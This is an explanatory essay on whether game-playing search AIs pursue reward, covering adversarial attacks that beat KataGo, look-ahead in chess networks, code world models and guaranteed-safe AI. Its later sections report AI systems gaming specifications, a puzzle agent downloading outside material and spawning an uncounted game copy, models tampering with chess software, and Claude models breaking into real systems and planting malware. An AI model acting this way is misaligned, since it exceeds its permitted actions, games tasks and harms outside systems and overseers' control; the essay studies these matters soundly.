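Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. Turner thinks the essay's main lesson also applies to AlphaZero, because its search relies on a trained network's evaluations. The whole program may therefore pursue something that accompanied high scores in past games, such as capturing pieces, instead of the score itself.

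Turner would call a program reward-driven if it were effective and got most of its optimization from direct search. In the comments on another essay, *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, Turner says AlphaZero doesn't fit this description because it was still extremely good without the search.

Gwern replies that a large enough search works through the whole game tree and scores every ending with the true result, so errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the outcome. On this view, the network is a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the search from repeating work, and adding a cache to a program doesn't change what the program computes. Gwern also notes that such programs give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead and take large risks when they are behind, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

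This style of play is good evidence that the programs pursue wins rather than territory. It is weaker evidence about the search, because training also teaches the value network to predict wins. Even without search, the network should rate a safe small lead above a risky large one.

Beren Millidge takes a position between the two. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes direct optimizers, which compare specific courses of action by their reward, from amortized optimizers, which learn a mapping from situations to good answers. Millidge regards programs like AlphaGo as a mixture of both, in which the network guides the search and learns from its results.

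AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without the search don't show how much of its optimization comes from the search. There is no agreed way to calculate that share, and the network got much of its skill by imitating earlier searches. An easier question is how much search the program needs to correct a particular mistake.

### From the limit to a real budget

Suppose a chess position has two legal moves. A quiet move has an average value of 0.3, and a sacrifice gives immediate checkmate, but the network gives the sacrifice a prior of only 2%. With c set to 1.5 and untried moves starting at a value of 0, the search first tries the sacrifice after about 185 simulations. The rules engine then returns +1, and the search keeps choosing the sacrifice until it becomes the most visited move, after about 370 simulations in total. AlphaZero's 800 simulations in training would be enough. If the prior were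 0.2%, the sacrifice would need about 22,000 simulations to become the most visited move, which AlphaZero could still complete in less than half a second at match speed.

The exploration bonus of a neglected move keeps growing with the total number of visits, so the search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero. This supports Gwern's claim about the limit, but getting close to that limit can take an enormous number of simulations. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyzed a game in which the program can stop or continue at each of 20 steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing all 20 times gives 1. An AlphaZero-style search would need more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations to find the best line, although there are only about a million sequences of 20 choices.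 *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* had already found a similar problem with UCT, an older search rule that also visits every branch infinitely often in the limit.

Orseau and Munos chose this game to be as misleading as possible, and their proof assumes that the network favors neither choice. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that such worst-case results don't explain why tree search succeeds at Go with a limited number of simulations. Evidence about how search performs with realistic numbers of simulations has to come from programs that people use.

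### A win by passing

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead, but had no access to the network's weights.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker, which won against KataGo only because of how computers score Go.

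A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then remove the stones they agree are dead, meaning that their owner could not have saved them. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which KataGo was using, every stone left on the board counts as alive. An empty area scores for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attacker secured one corner and scattered weak stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the attacker then passed too, ending the game.

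Suppose the attacker's corner covers 60 of the board's 361 points. The remaining area contains 50 KataGo stones, 10 of the attacker's stones, which are weak, and 241 empty points. Human players would remove the weak stones, and KataGo would win 301 to 60. Under the computer rules, if every empty region in KataGo's area touches one of the weak stones, KataGo scores only its 50 stones and the attacker wins with 70.

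KataGo had trained under these rules, and its network receives the rules in force as part of its input. Passing was a mistake by the engine's score, although some Go players dismissed the result as a win on a technicality. The network had probably learned to pass when far ahead because doing so seldom lost it a training game. If so, the habit had correlated with winning in the past, as Turner describes.

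A modest search can correct this mistake because the end of the game is only two passes away. With 8 simulations per move, KataGo still lost 88% of games to an attacker that reproduced KataGo's search exactly. With enough simulations to check what happens if the opponent also passes, the search finds the loss. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that prohibits KataGo from passing until its territory is completely secure, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

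### Circular groups

A new attacker trained against this protected version found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group. KataGo usually predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

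KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with circular groups. The original attack stopped working, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo. They also trained their own version through nine rounds, in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. A companion page, *Iterated adversarial training*, gives results for a new attack called "atari" on that version. The attack is named after the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture next move.

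| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | Original circular | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defense | Original circular | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, no defense | Original circular | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on circular groups | Retrained circular | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on circular groups | Retrained circular | 100,000 | 17.5% |
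| December 2023, more such training | New circular | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more such training | New circular | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | "Atari" circular | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | "Atari" circular | 4,096 | 4% |

Some of these figures come from only 40 or 50 games. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. They also replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and circular attacks beat that version too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn to judge such groups.

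The results for the "atari" attack fit Gwern's account, since eight times as much search nearly eliminated the error. In the other cases, more search helped, but KataGo still lost many games. When a commenter raised these attacks, Gwern replied that programs without planning tend to be even more vulnerable. This is a reason to use search, but the amounts of search people normally use do not correct an error that still loses most games at ten million visits.

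The attacks exploit KataGo's errors about which positions win. Once its search finds the coming capture, its predicted chance of winning collapses, and nothing suggests that it favors circular groups for any reason other than winning. Turner is therefore right that the trained evaluator can decide the outcome at realistic search budgets, but the KataGo results give little support to the further idea that the program pursues a different goal.

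### Look-ahead inside chess networks

A network might also do some planning of its own, which the outer search does not control. The clearest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested its network on puzzles with a single winning line. The player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Three kinds of test suggested that the network represents that later move before choosing the first:

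- The researchers replaced the network's internal activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. The squares where the player's two moves land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice.
- They cut a single connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. This often made the correct move much less likely.
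- They trained a simple probe to predict the later move from the network's internal activity.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

The network can find a solution internally and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the full network got wrong. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The same three tests showed that look-ahead was still working in these positions.

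Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favor safe play, such as protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When they adjusted the network's activity to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They did this causal analysis on only one network, and they measured safety with formulas from an older version of Stockfish, which may not match the network's own concepts.

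The researchers also checked whether the training was to blame by running Leela's training search on the same puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and the network applied a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games. The full program finds the solutions with enough search, but the network's last layer makes it need more.

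Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced a similar mistake through a newer Leela network. In one position, the queen can give checkmate immediately, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute this to the network overweighting defensive considerations around one pawn. They also found that the network evaluates candidate moves along largely parallel pathways.

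The preference for safe play is the closest thing in these studies to an aim other than the goal of the search. It comes from training, it can override a solution the network has already found, and the engine's score does not justify it in these positions. But the preference is about king safety in chess, and the look-ahead it overrides consists of chess moves.

### Stray aims in a network that sees only the game

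A network like AlphaZero's has little opportunity to develop a goal about the computer it runs on, because none of its inputs describes that computer. For example, it can't detect that someone is about to switch the computer off.

Training doesn't reward the network for representing the computer either, unless moves can affect the hardware, as in the hypothetical operator's scheme with castling. Turner's account of learning supports the same conclusion. If training mostly strengthens computations that a network already performs, a network that starts with random weights and sees only chess has no computations about computers to strengthen.

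Such a network can still behave unexpectedly in positions unlike those in its training. It might overvalue a safe king or a ring of stones, or have a preference that no chess player would recognize. These are all preferences about boards, and the search limits their effect because AlphaZero's value scale stops at +1. If the network overrated positions that lead to long games, the search would favor them while it had only estimates to compare. Once the search found a forced checkmate, the rules engine would return +1 for that line, and no estimate could be higher.

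Three changes could remove these limits. Programmers could give the network other inputs, such as the processor's load or the time until a scheduled shutdown. These inputs alone would probably have little effect. If every training game allowed 800 simulations regardless of the load, the network would gain nothing by using them.

The training data could also change if results depended on the load. A network given the load as input might then learn to prefer moves that keep it low. AlphaTensor similarly learned to find algorithms suited to particular chips, with running times as its only information about the hardware.

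The third change, starting from a pretrained network, would make the largest difference, because a language model has already learned about computers, chess programs and shutdown from text. Turner acknowledges that starting reinforcement learning from such a model changes the initial computations, but does not analyze that change. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela to today's reasoning models, in which a language model guides a search over possible chains of thought and then learns from the successful ones. Unlike those language models, Leela's network started training without any knowledge from outside chess.

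If programmers kept AlphaZero's engine and search but used a language model to evaluate positions, the model could, in principle, give higher ratings to positions that lead to long games because it predicts that it will keep running until the game ends. The search would then favour long games whenever it couldn't reach the end of the game, even though every transition in the tree followed the rules of chess. Nobody has reported a case like this. The theorem prover that Vamshi and Yang tested also used a language model to guide a search, but the fault they found was a loophole in Lean.

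Further training on game results would penalize the inflated ratings, since the evaluator is trained to predict who wins. But it would mainly correct them in positions like those in training. KataGo's misjudgment of circular groups and Leela's failure to solve some puzzles show that errors can remain in other positions.

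## How far hand-written task models can be extended

Chess requires far less knowledge than a language model would bring to AlphaZero's search. Many useful tasks, such as managing a data center, require that broader knowledge, and nobody has written a complete rulebook for them. Developers could have a language model write an engine for such a task, or they could give the task to a general agent, which pursues many different goals without a separate engine for each.

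### What a general agent has to learn

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals unless it has learned a predictive model of its environment. The latest version of the proof, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
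- The agent observes the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

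Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. For n greater than 1, anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the agent's first move commits it to one of two bets: that an action will lead to a certain state at most r times in 50 attempts, or that it will do so more than r times. If the true probability is 0.7, a competent agent takes the second bet when r is small and switches to the first when r is near 35. The switching point gives an estimate of about 35/50 for the probability, and we can find it without looking inside the agent.

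The bound applies to the faulty score register if the state includes the register, the program starts a new game whenever one ends, and the odd sequence of moves counts as one action. If that action works with probability 0.7, the error for an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is at most 0.097, so the estimate is above 0.6. That exceeds the one-half threshold for choosing the odd sequence, so this agent's policy must contain enough information to show that the sequence is worth choosing. Whether the agent uses it depends on the agent's goal, which the theorem does not specify.

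The bound is much looser for rare events. If P is 0.001, the same agent's estimate can be wrong by 0.0067, more than six times the true value. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may not need to learn such transitions. An agent that only has to reach its goal at the next step may not need to learn any transitions, since the researchers constructed one that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are.

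In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe the whole state, and shows that goals made up of only two different sub-goals are enough for the proof.

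AlphaZero doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its only goal is to win, and skill at winning doesn't guarantee that it could move its king to a corner and back on request. Chess also violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because a captured piece never returns. Even a chess program that could pursue any goal on the board would need a model only of chess, because the theorem covers only the environment in which the goals are set.

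For the data center, that environment includes the machines. An agent that can achieve varied goals there can't be kept ignorant of how the machines respond. Richens and colleagues stress that they proved only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. People could still confine the agent's objective with a fixed reward or a limit on its actions, but not by leaving the machines out of its model.

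### Engines written by language models

A code world model is an engine that a language model writes, usually in Python. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describe Google DeepMind's version, which prepares for a new game in four steps:

1. **Record.** The system plays five games with random moves and records every state, legal action, observation and reward.
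2. **Write.** The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules in ordinary English and the five records. It writes functions for the legal moves, the next state, the reward and the end of the game.
3. **Test.** The system turns each recorded transition into tests of the code. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and revises the program, until every test passes or the budget runs out.
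4. **Search.** Monte Carlo tree search runs the finished program, with 1,000 simulations per move.

For games with hidden cards, the language model also writes a function that guesses what the player can't see. The model can write value functions too, and the system keeps the one that wins a tournament.

Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten games. They had invented four of these, so Gemini could not have seen the rules of those four in training. In the five games without hidden information, the system learned a correct engine every time and played about as well as the same search did with the real game code. It beat or matched Gemini choosing moves directly in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War, one of the invented games.

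Gin rummy was the hardest game to program because scoring a hand takes several steps. After 500 calls to the language model, the code still predicted fewer than 80% of test transitions correctly. The code did well against Gemini mainly because Gemini played badly and often forfeited.

Passing all the tests doesn't guarantee a correct engine. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) gave a small board game a tiebreak that compares the players' material when a game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent planners. An engine without this rule could pass every test based on random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the states its planner visited. Yet an equivalent planner scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% in a fair match.

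If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, the chance that N random games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. For the tiebreak, this chance is 88% with five games and 8% with a hundred. Aguilar Martín multiplies it by the loss from not having the rule, here 0.091 points per game, to estimate the expected harm from missing the rule in testing. In another constructed game, a faulty function for guessing hidden information passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

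Aguilar Martín also found that the language models correctly coded the rules in their instructions but never inferred the missing tiebreak from examples, even examples chosen to show it. This is a weakness for learning new games, but it could help with confinement. If a language model codes only what the rulebook contains, faults in the program that produced the records are unlikely to end up in the engine.

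The testing step, however, creates some pressure to reproduce faults in the game program. Suppose one of the recorded games comes from the program with the faulty score register, which overwrote a loss with a win. An engine that follows the rules would predict a loss and fail the test, so the language model could pass only by adding an exception.

Language models sometimes write code to satisfy a mistaken test. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave them programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The models could decline to submit, but they often submitted code that passed all the tests, including the wrong one. An exception covering a single recorded position would rarely matter in later games, but if the language model generalized it to every use of the odd sequence, the search could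 find and exploit it.

### What is confined when a language model writes the engine

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes code world models as cleanly separating the language model, which writes the code, from the world model, which runs it. During the search for a move, the language model's wider knowledge can affect the choice only through that code. For example, a language model that can explain how processors work may still write a Connect Four engine with no variable for a processor. The argument that AlphaZero is confined therefore applies here too.

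The argument still requires the engine to be closed, and this needs more checking when a language model wrote the engine. A Python program can read files or the system clock if the computer allows it, but a game engine does not need to. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what the engine must provide: the legal actions, the next state, whose turn it is, the rewards and what each player observes. Developers can therefore block the code's access to everything outside the engine without making it less useful, and they can also read the code to check it.

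None of this restricts the language model. In DeepMind's system, the model runs only before play begins, and a separate search chooses the moves. In other systems, the same agent writes the engine, plans with it and acts.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested such an agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. The agent writes its current theory of the game as a Python program, checks that the program reproduces everything observed so far, and uses it to look for a plan. While a plan runs, a helper program compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops the plan at the first difference. The agent also has to keep simplifying its program so that general rules replace lists of special cases.

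The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 as its language model and 8 with GPT-5.4. Its average scores, which reflect how efficiently it played compared with people, were 58% and 41%, respectively. Leading AI systems had scored below 1% on the benchmark in March 2026. This suggests that language models can sometimes infer rules when they can choose their own experiments, an option Aguilar Martín's models did not have.

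The Python programs in these experiments modeled only the games, but the agent could also read files and run other software. Rodionov examined runs from earlier versions of the set-up. One agent appeared to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another appeared to have started a second copy of its game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Rodionov discarded the old results, blocked both methods, and reports no such behavior since.

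The agent could choose both actions because it reasoned in text as well as searching its Python program. A search of the program alone could not have chosen either one, because neither was a move in the game. An explicit task model therefore confines a system only if the search of that model controls everything the system does.

### A general agent given the same task

Chess allows a direct comparison with AlphaZero. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) gave language models access to a computer and told them to win against a strong chess engine. Some were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by interfering with the game's software in 37% of trials, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried this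 only after being told that normal play would not work.

AlphaZero has the same goal but can consider only chess moves. The language models received the goal as a sentence, could type any command the computer accepted, and had learned about files and programs from their training data. The instruction to win did not prevent them from using that knowledge or entering commands other than chess moves.

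Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues regard the chess experiment as a single toy case and tested models in eight other settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant had to decide whether to show its user a message recommending a replacement for the assistant. Every leading model they tested took the unintended option at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often overall, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

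In four pairs of models, developers had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning. The second model exploited its task more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger in the coding settings (301%) than in the others (43%), possibly because much of the training had used coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to exploit tasks, because the earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings. Explicit instructions not to exploit the task reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

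In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model was given a fictional scenario and the task of retrieving a secret from a target machine. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, it did.

The models responded to the evidence in different ways:

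- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. It put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognized its mistake and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the test, the model usually continued, so the stop may have been luck.
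- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized this.

Anthropic had less time to study the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation. Its later assessment attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer the systems were real, then reran the model from that point. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief in a simulation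 therefore seems to explain little of what it did.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems, because the later tests really were simulations and the models said so before acting.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. But by the causal test of Everitt and colleagues, the models acquired instrumental goals outside it, because breaking into other systems was a step towards retrieving the secret. A final goal limited to the task therefore did not keep their instrumental goals within it.

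A task description doesn't restrict the states a model can plan over the way a rules engine does. AlphaZero can't plan to use the internet because its engine has no state in which it is online. Claude's task description said that it had no internet access, but Claude could only treat that statement as evidence to weigh against what it observed, and the statement was false. A limit on what the models' actions could reach would have kept them away from real systems. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

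### Models that must include everything that could cause harm

Explicit models can also serve the opposite purpose of checking a capable system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Omohundro, who devised the chess robot, is one of its 17 authors. The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

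The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Suppose the specification requires the room around a chess computer to stay below 30°C. A chess engine has no variable for temperature, so no proof about its states can show that the room stays cool. The verifier's model would have to include the processor's heat and the room's ventilation, though not the color of the walls. Omitting temperature from that model would make the guarantee worthless, even though the same omission in the engine prevents the search from choosing moves for their effect on temperature.

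The planner's model can be separate from the verifier's. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the AI system to be built in any particular way, so AlphaZero could go on searching its chess engine while a verifier checked its moves against a model of the room. This would not add temperature to the planner's own model. For a data-center agent, the verifier would have to rule out harmful uses of the agent's knowledge of machines. The specification must also have an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy it completely and gain nothing by optimizing further.

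Engineers already write suitable models by hand for some aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this is possible for systems that deal directly with people or the world economy. They suggest, among other options, having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which would extend code world models to a much larger subject. They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each could provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as Dreamer's model, is at level 1. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it.

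Aguilar Martín's missing tiebreak shows how hard that checking could be. A rule that random tests almost never trigger can decide half the games between competent planners. A capable AI system might likewise create situations that its developers' tests never covered.

The main objection to the programme is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

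They also argue that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives this reply some support by providing a way to extract a model from any sufficiently capable agent, and they suggest using such models for safety. But the theorem's bound is loosest for rare transitions, which a safety guarantee may depend on. If the true chance of an accident is one in a thousand, the extracted model from the earlier example could estimate it as zero.

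Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a model good enough for a useful guarantee.

Because people's behavior is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a set of possible responses, with a proof that covers all of them. Such a model is a sound over-approximation if it includes everything the person might do. Keeping the set small enough is difficult. If the model allows a person to respond to a message in any way, including by hurting someone, the verifier can't prove that any message is safe.

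*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense of the paper by one of its authors, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the main published critics. A commenter there called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be both feasible and informative. Another comment asked how anyone would construct such an over-approximation for human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would be left if developers used powerful AI only where they could verify its results.

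A more sympathetic commenter thought that much of the programme was at an early stage but agreed with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that securing software is valuable. Software is a favorable case because programming languages can have exact definitions, as Lean does, so a verifier doesn't need a model of human behavior to prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. The proof still assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. If a fault in the memory chips could break that assumption, the verifier's model would have to include the chips.
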